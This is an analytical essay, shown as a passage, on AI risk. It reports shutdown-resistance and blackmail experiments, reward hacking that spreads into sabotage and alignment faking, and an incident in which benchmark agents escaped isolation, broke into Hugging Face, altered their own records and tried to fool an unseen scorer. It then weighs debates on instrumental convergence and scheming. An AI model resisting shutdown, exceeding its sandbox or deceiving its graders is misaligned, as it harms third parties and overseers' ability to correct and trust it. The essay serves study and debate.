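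Thorstad also points out that nobody stood to be significantly harmed in Palisade's experiment, that it used a single task, and that most cases of resistance came from one model. An Anthropic experiment from the same year did involve a victim, though a fictional one. Claude 4 learned from invented emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model may have been continuing the story, since the plot was so neat. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also note that changing how strongly models suspected they were being tested changed how they behaved in such experiments.

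### When the agent can check who is asking

The latest experiments place the request to stop within ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, took records of agents at work, cut them off at various points and inserted a request to shut down. The agent could check whether the request carried its operator's signature. The group ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models, using six kinds of request, such as a plain order to stop and a warning that the budget was nearly spent.

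Agents failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also tested unsigned requests on the command-line tasks. In a separate trial without signatures, they planted false orders to stop in files that the agents had to read, which the agents should have ignored and kept working.

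| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped by a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

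Much of the apparent resistance in the third column is probably distrust of unsigned requests. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests and none of the signed ones, and it obeyed only one planted order. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored either kind of request, but it also obeyed most of the planted orders. A low rate of resistance may therefore mean only that the agent lets anyone switch it off.

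In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine, so distrust doesn't explain all of them. The reasons agents gave varied with the setting. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, which agents gave in 39% of the failures to stop. On the programming tasks, agents gave no reason in about half the failures. In the developers' sessions, the most common reason, at 26%, was that the task came first, and in another 8% the agent said it had nearly finished. Kimi K3 took the budget warning as a reason to hurry. None of the reasons frequent enough for the group to list separately concerned the agent's own survival, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

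If agents resist stopping because their work is unfinished, we might expect them to resist more as they get closer to finishing, as the coffee robot has most to lose just before it delivers. This happened on the programming tasks, where failures to stop rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end, and from 1.6% to 6.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the command-line tasks, the rate peaked around the middle and then fell, largely because Qwen treated the requests as suspicious less often.

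Models sometimes also protect other models, which a concern for their own survival can't easily explain. Fortune (2026) reported in April on experiments at the University of California in which models acted to stop other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing the way people in their training text protect one another, or that they might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If the second suggestion is right, an aversion to harm is making the models harder to control.

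### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that they had trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with faulty tests, which let the models get full marks by cheating. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. According to Jose and Stastny's summary of the results, the models learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding tests. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this kind of spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

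The Anthropic group also trained models with a prompt that described the cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. These models still cheated, but they did not show the wider misconduct.

Jose and Stastny repeated both parts with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. They then scored the model's conduct in other situations, including one where it could blackmail somebody to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour, and another where it could gain a bigger role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations, while those whose training never led to cheating did not. When the prompt permitted the cheating, the scores were close to those of models that had never cheated.

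The effect of permission isn't settled. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny's result comes from five training runs per condition, with one model and a prompt that revealed the cheats.

They also tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model before the coding tasks on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate, but this opinion was a misleading guide to its conduct. After it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had read no such documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

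### An act or a character

The model performs much the same act and earns the same reward whether or not the prompt permits the cheating. If training taught it only that act, the training prompt couldn't affect how it later treats a colleague. Turner argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded act. Without permission, these may include something like "I break rules when that earns reward". With permission, they may be closer to "I do what the prompt asks", which wouldn't lead to blackmail in an office where nobody asks for it.

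Many researchers describe this as a change of character. They think a model learns to produce many kinds of speaker from its training text, and later training selects one, normally a helpful assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to write insecure code without disclosing that it is insecure. A malicious or sarcastic character would be more likely to write such code than a competent assistant, so the training shifts the model towards that sort of character, who also behaves badly in other situations.

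Researchers have found some direct evidence for this inside the networks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after they were trained to behave badly in one narrow area. They found patterns of activity that correspond to misaligned characters, and a "toxic persona" pattern controlled the misconduct most strongly. Misconduct spread beyond that area after reinforcement learning as well as after imitation, and training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the spread. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single pattern. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

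Other explanations are possible. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one that doesn't involve a character, in which training on one pattern spills over to others that lie close to it in the network because they often occurred together in the original text. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the idea of a selected character doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. The model might instead have learned to pursue whatever an evaluator rewards, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as a general tendency that carries over from one faulty test to others. That would explain cheating on new tests better than it explains framing a colleague, where there is no test to pass.

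Permission may also work partly by tying the cheating to the words of the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated almost every time during training with an added instruction that pointed to the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed that instruction. The models seem to have learned a habit that the instruction triggers. Such a habit could coexist with an assistant's usual character, so both explanations could be true.

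These experiments suggest that a language model's attitudes to different misdeeds are linked, much as Thorstad's attitudes to robbery and blackmail are. Marking down harmful answers may therefore protect against harms that no rater thought of. But the same link makes a mistaken reward more damaging. If a model can cheat on a coding test, the test lets through bad code, and each reward for cheating may also weaken the model's aversion to other misdeeds.

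### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, several of these tendencies appeared together outside an experiment. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but many of them contacted one another, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model running with fewer safeguards than publicly available models.

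METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the main days of the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

At first the agents seemed to be looking for answers to copy, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, and OpenAI still names attempts to look up solutions as a main cause. In METR's more specific account, many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use couldn't be exploited. They soon worked out the answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer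 worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

The agents harmed Hugging Face as a side effect of trying to pass a test, and neither report gives any sign that they wanted to damage it or were trying to survive. METR found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, so the prospect of passing outweighed whatever aversion to harm they had learned in training. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused, but another then told it to go ahead and set a deadline of six minutes.

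The agents behaved more as if training by reward had given them the goal of getting high reward than as if it had taught them a narrow habit. They reasoned at length about a scorer they had never seen and planned experiments to learn its rules, much as Cohen and Hutter's imaginary agent puts a piece of paper in front of its camera. Some tried to alter the records of their own actions, and when they explained why, the aim was always to deceive the scorer, not people. Over time, some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful to the group. Acquiring resources for a goal that many agents share is close to what Bostrom predicted.

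The agents' behaviour doesn't perfectly fit reward maximisation. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent that maximised only its own reward would have needed something in return for doing this. METR attributes the behaviour partly to a general inclination to help peers, and OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents were meant to work together. The incident also doesn't meet Turner's standard for a reward seeker, because an agent with an impossible task can't choose between the task and the reward.

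How training produced this conduct is less clear. METR did not investigate that question, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read the enormous records. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the research model. It found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools to cheat, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the conduct. If so, the agents had no penalty to learn from, because training rewarded the behaviour its designers wanted to prevent.

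The impossible tasks gave the agents the same problem as the blocked jobs in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way out of such tasks as one cause of the incident. In the follow-up with the Gemini models, when agents had an approved way to report a blocked job and the report counted as completing it, the number of runs with shortcuts fell from 13 in 18 to 4. In one of those four, the agent filed the report only after it had overridden the controls and finished the job.

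## Arguments by absurd consequence on both sides

The agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead with it. Critics of the case for AI risk had argued for years that a machine clever enough to defeat us would be too clever to act so badly against our wishes. Their argument is a reductio, which derives something absurd from the opponent's premise and concludes that the premise is false.

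A reductio nearly always depends on premises besides the one it attacks, so a defender of that premise can resist in more than one way. For example, the rule that one must never lie seems absurd when a murderer asks where your friend is hiding and the truth would get your friend killed. A defender of the rule could deny that the conclusion follows, because you can refuse to answer without lying. They could accept the conclusion, as Kant did, and hold that lying would be wrong even then. Or they could reject a different premise, such as the claim that a false answer to a murderer counts as a lie.

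### The dopamine drip

In 2012 Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that no such machine could exist. Bill Hibbard had raised a similar objection in 2006 to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI trained to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He argued that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

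In Loosemore's version, a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its knowledge goes out of date and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. If its programmers told it that the drip was exactly the sort of mistake such a mind can make, it would go ahead only if it disregarded the warning, which Loosemore describes as a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought a machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it weren't would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In a revised version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claimed only that it would make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer".

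Rob Bensinger had already answered an earlier version of the argument by denying that the conclusion follows, because an AI can understand perfectly what we mean and still not care. Suppose its objective scores each person's dopamine, with 10 for the drip and 7 for the best ordinary life. The AI correctly predicts that everyone would refuse the drip, but the objective has no term for refusals, so the drip still scores 10.

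An AI can also doubt all its beliefs without doubting its goal. A number to maximise isn't a claim about anything, so the AI can't discover that it is false. Loosemore's contradiction appears only if the AI treats its objective as a report of what its programmers intended. In that case, their protest is new evidence about what they intended, and the AI should abandon the dopamine drip. Everitt and colleagues designed an agent that treats corrections in roughly this way. Loosemore gives a good argument for building AI this way, but he doesn't show that every powerful AI would work like this.

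He is on firmer ground about checking. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that had to check its plans with the programmers would rewire them before asking. If their approval is one more thing to maximise, rewiring may be the cheapest way to get it. If the AI faces a hard limit, under which it may not act until they have answered, it can't start with their brains. (It could still mislead them when it asks.)

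One proposal is to tell the AI to adopt our real meaning once it is clever enough to understand it. Bensinger replied that programmers have to write that instruction into an early version that doesn't yet understand it. If they specify the target slightly wrongly, the AI will improve itself towards the wrong thing, and becoming more intelligent won't lead it to correct the target.

This dispute reflects an old one about whether learning more should change what we want. Followers of David Hume think beliefs should fit the world, while desires are beyond rational criticism (Oxford University Press, 2015). Bensinger's reply fits that view. So does *Orthogonality* (If Anyone Builds It), which imagines aliens who value having a prime number of stones in their nests and argues that greater intelligence wouldn't make them care about something else. Kantians think reason can also criticise what we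 want. Even if they are right, people often want things they have no good reason to want, so Loosemore would still have to show that a machine built to maximise dopamine would stop when it saw that it ought to.

### "Fetch the coffee!"

LeCun doubted that anyone would give a superintelligent machine an objective with no safeguards. *Fetch The Coffee!*, an online essay from October 2019, defends his position more strongly than he did. It begins with what a robot has to know to fetch coffee, including whose coffee it is, how much to bring, whether it should arrive dry or in water, whether the robot may freeze it to prevent spills, and whether a downloaded picture of a cup would do.

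The essay describes a simple machine called the "Javan Roomba", a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder on top. Its programmers have settled nearly everything in advance, so it never has to work out what a request means. Russell's warning is about a "Promethean Servant", which can obey requests it never trained for. The servant has to work out from general knowledge that the person wants a cupful, soon, within arm's reach, and delivered by a reasonably direct route. The warning also requires that the same knowledge lead the servant to count a delivery that kills somebody as a complete success, which the essay considers absurd.

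On this view, Russell's example is persuasive partly because it mixes the two machines. The mathematics fits the Roomba, for which the human is only something that a button switches off, but the words "fetch the coffee" make us picture the servant. The essay concludes only that it may be hard to build a generally intelligent machine without also getting some safeguards, since it would take a special explanation for a servant to understand everything about a request except that it shouldn't kill to fulfil it.

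Commenters rejected a different premise, that the servant wants to fetch coffee. They argued that its goal is to satisfy requests, or whatever rough version of that its designers managed to specify, and that fetching coffee is only the current means. The servant could explain and follow a sensible plan for fetching coffee while breeding creatures in the basement whose requests were easier to satisfy. Its sensible behaviour when fetching coffee would be no evidence of how it pursued that goal in other ways.

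The essay also suggests that such a servant would have to be uncertain what a request meant, a safeguard Russell favours. Suppose a safe route to the coffee scores 0.95 on every interpretation, while a deadly route scores 1 if the person wants coffee at any cost and 0 if they want it without anyone being hurt. The servant takes the safe route as long as it gives the harmless interpretation a probability above 5%. One commenter objected that the outcome then depends on how the servant decides which interpretations are plausible. It also depends on how each interpretation scores the routes. If a third interpretation gives higher scores for more coffee, with no upper limit, it could outweigh the others even at a tiny probability.

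Capable language models are the closest thing yet to the Promethean Servant, and they weaken Bensinger's point about timing. *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be* notes that these models start by learning from vast amounts of human text, so they have to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. Developers can therefore train a model towards a concept it already has. The paper adds that a model may know what these words mean without being motivated by them.

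The experiments with agents support both points. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' agents rarely took a forbidden shortcut when the approved route was open, even on jobs that were new to them. *Fetch The Coffee!* predicts this kind of safeguard, though it didn't arise on its own, since developers had trained the models to behave well. But most of the agents that did break the rules had opened them first. Like the Hugging Face agents, they seem to have known what people wanted and acted against it anyway.

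### Vacuum cleaners and chess programs

Russell told *Vanity Fair* that if you give a machine "any goal whatsoever", it has a reason to preserve its own existence. In this sense of "goal", a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning the floor, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from switching it off. So the claim seems false.

Taken literally, it is false. The careful version of the thesis survives, because it covers fewer machines. *Instrumental Convergence*, a reference article, describes an instrumental strategy as one that you select because you expect it to achieve some later state. A machine therefore has to meet several conditions before its goal gives it a reason to guard its switch:

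- It chooses actions by predicting their results.
- Its model of the world includes the switch, and what happens after someone uses it.
- It has an action that affects the switch or the person.
- At its discount factor, the reward it saves is worth more than the action costs.

A vacuum cleaner that turns round when it bumps into a chair doesn't meet even the first of these conditions. But a machine needs very little foresight to defeat its designer's intentions. Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who connected his Roomba to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions with the front bumper. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because collisions at the back went unpunished. This required only a movement it could already make, whereas guarding a switch requires a model of the switch.

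*Against Instrumental Convergence*, another online essay, uses a harder case, a chess program that does plan ahead. The program searches for ways to win, but only among chess moves, so its plans never include drugging its opponent or seizing more computers. A commenter replied that instrumental convergence still holds within the game, because the program will often carry out a subplan that helps with many other plans. Strong programs do tend to protect their queens, whatever attack they are planning.

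The essay's author objected that convergence is hardly worth worrying about if it stays harmlessly on the chessboard. Bostrom had imagined a machine that turned the Earth into computing hardware just to test the Riemann hypothesis, in pure mathematics. But the subject of a goal doesn't limit what a machine can model or do. Bostrom's machine has an abstract goal and a detailed model of the Earth. A chess program with the same model and a pair of arms would be Omohundro's chess robot, and the argument for safety would no longer apply to it.

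Suppose a random change during training made AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, try to acquire more computing power. This wouldn't help it win simulated games, so training would probably discard the change. The essay's author conceded that if an agent is sometimes switched off in training and loses reward as a result, training will favour agents that resist being switched off. A commenter replied that nobody can guarantee that training will be free of such shutdowns. That seems a serious problem for agents that learn to do long jobs on real computers, where processes crash and run out of time.

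In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argued that the machines of 2019 were harmless because essentially none of them was autonomous. Developers trained them in advance, and they then did their task without regard to the objective, so they could not invent a new strategy for achieving it. This fairly describes a photo classifier, but not the agents that tried to work out, during a test, how an unseen scorer would mark them.

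### A correct but unnatural solution

Zador also argued that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best strategy are probably "close to a set of measure 0", so a randomly chosen scenario would almost never be one of them. He compared the coffee problem to finding two numbers that add up to 4. The killer robot's plan is like answering 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural or likely. He suggested that people think of this plan because killing is one of the solutions humans tend to fall back on.

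Russell replied only that killing was optimal in the decision process he had defined. He could also have rejected the premise that a rare solution is an unlikely choice. Any single pair of numbers that adds up to 4, including 2 and 2, has measure zero among all such pairs. The equation gives no reason to prefer one pair, but a maximiser picks the pair with the highest score, whether or not it looks natural to us. If the score is the first number, and both numbers must lie between −1,000 and 1,000, the best pair is 1,000 and −996, which is odder than Zador's. If the score is the product of the two numbers, the best pair is 2 and 2.

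Zador's claim about scenarios is different, and we can test a small version of it with the single-coffee robot. The robot does best to press the button that disables the human whenever the chance *p* that the human will stop it exceeds the expected loss *c* from pressing, measured in coffees. If *p* and *c* are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, pressing is best in half of all cases. If *c* can instead be anything up to 10, pressing is best in 5% of cases. So lethal solutions can be rare when the expected loss from killing is large, as it surely is for any machine we know of that might try to kill everyone, but 5% is far from measure zero. The figure also depends on the range of *c*, which Zador never gave.

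Turner later wrote in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the debate lacked formal grounding. His own theorems specify how to count, though critics dispute the method.

### Counting goals and counting networks

People on both sides make claims about what most minds are like. *Against Instrumental Convergence* asserts that most minds able to run a paperclip factory would run it just well enough to pass our test, and do nothing more. A commenter objected that "most" has no meaning until someone specifies how we are sampling minds. The same objection applies to people who expect the worst because most possible goals are bad.

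Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines an argument that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. According to the argument, an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well until training is over is the best way to pursue it. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour.

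Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. A network overfits if it gives the right answers on its training examples but fails on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because generalising requires a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on the new examples. By this reasoning, we should expect training to produce networks that overfit, but trained networks usually generalise.

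Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 example problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that assign an answer to every problem has about 430 million digits. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples also has about 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from these would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting each new sum right, but the trained network learned to add.

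Networks can represent the bad functions, so the count can't be rescued by assuming otherwise. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and no better than chance on the rest. These networks usually have parameters close to those of networks that generalise well, but training doesn't reach them unless someone deliberately steers it there.

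Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possible outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to show what is wrong with this rule. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we pick the chord's two end points at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, it is 1/4. The probability depends on what we mean by "random", which has no single meaning for goals either.

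In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments that count possible goals to a creationist argument that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. A random draw would almost never produce either one, but evolution could get from one to the other in small steps. Developers also work in steps, starting from human-written data and earlier models, so we can infer little about the minds they will build from the proportion of bad minds among all conceivable minds.

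Defenders of counting replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted settings of a network's weights, since those are what training sets. Many different settings can compute the same function. Suppose 100 bits describe all the weights. If one function fixes 20 of those bits, 2⁸⁰ settings compute it. If another fixes 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ settings do, about a trillion times fewer. A count of settings therefore favours simple functions, and addition is much simpler than a list of arbitrary answers, so the parody fails when settings are counted.

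But if simple goals are more likely, the original argument changes too, because the number of complicated goals no longer matters much. A critic in the same discussion asked what counting goals still added to the argument, and gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

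The defenders answered that the simplest design might leave the goal open. A network could contain the equivalent of "pursue the following goal", with the goal itself filled in by accident. Any goal would do, because a capable planner would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. *Scheming AIs* warns against confusing the simplicity of a whole set of goals with the simplicity of any one goal in it, and regards some arguments of this kind as restatements of the counting argument.

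Belrose and Pope deny that networks have a separate slot for a goal. A network with such a slot would have to learn things that are useless for its present task in case the goal changed, and a network trained as a whole for one task usually does better than one assembled from reusable parts. They also doubt that an explicit objective inside a system would lead to scheming. A hospital program might, for example, ask a language model for many surgical plans and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. It would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating theatre for ever, rather than blackmail the management into cancelling operations. Patients would still go without their operations, even though the program hadn't schemed.

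Belrose and Pope's parody is also limited, however we count, because overfitting is easier to detect than scheming. A network that overfits fails when tested on new examples, so researchers could see the problem and work on it, but a schemer would pass the same test. The evidence that networks generalise is evidence about their behaviour, and two agents with different goals can behave the same way until their circumstances change. Belrose and Pope reply that talk of goals is only a way of describing behaviour. When a frog snaps at a fly, they see no need for a further fact about whether it was aiming at flies or at black dots. That is reasonable as long as the black dots the frog encounters are flies. But the laundry robot that avoids brown fur behaves just like one that avoids animals only until the family gets a hairless cat, which the first robot might then harm.

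The defenders' argument works only for an agent that can already plan far ahead and knows it is in training. One defender accepted that counting arguments would be negligible evidence of doom if there weren't other reasons to think this sort of scheming possible.

Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody can't support that figure, because refuting an argument that schemers are common doesn't show that they are rare. They also argue briefly that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle cue that it could get away with something. But language models can do this, at least for some cues. Fable 5, for example, obeyed signed requests to stop but ignored many unsigned ones.

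*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position. A commenter had argued that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any space we chose, unless we built in very specific information. The author replied that this was itself a counting argument about counting arguments. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily because it selects for them. We don't know how hard it is to select for "doesn't kill us". The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they get from how developers train these systems.

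That seems about right. Counting the possible goals gives us a reason not to assume that an agent will end up with a good one by luck, but we can't use the count to predict what training will do. Langosco and colleagues' experiments with coin-collecting agents are better evidence for that, because adding a little variety to the training made the agents much less likely to pursue the wrong goal.

The table adds three arguments from earlier sections: an agent with negative rewards destroys itself, an infinite punishment makes absurd threats dominate every decision, and a capable agent seizes its own reward button.

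| Argument | Premise under attack | Best way out |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine drip | A brilliant AI could pursue a disastrous version of our request | Deny that the conclusion follows: it can understand us and not care |
| "Fetch the coffee!" | A machine that understands requests might kill to fulfil one | Reject a different premise: that understanding a request supplies the motive to respect it |
| Vacuum cleaner and chess program | Goals give machines a reason to resist being switched off | Deny that the conclusion follows: neither machine models its switch |
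| Rarity of lethal solutions | Killing can be a maximiser's best plan | Reject a different premise: that a rare solution is an unlikely choice |
| Overfitting parody | Most goals are bad, so training will probably produce a bad one | Accept the conclusion, and argue from how training selects goals |
| Suicidal agent | Every reward maximiser protects itself | Accept the conclusion: it does so only if living promises more reward than death |
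| Infinite punishment | A severe enough punishment makes an agent sensibly cautious | Reject a different premise: that the punishment has to be unlimited |
| Seized reward button | Rewarding good behaviour makes a capable agent behave well | Reject a different premise: that every trained agent pursues reward. For agents that do, accept the conclusion |
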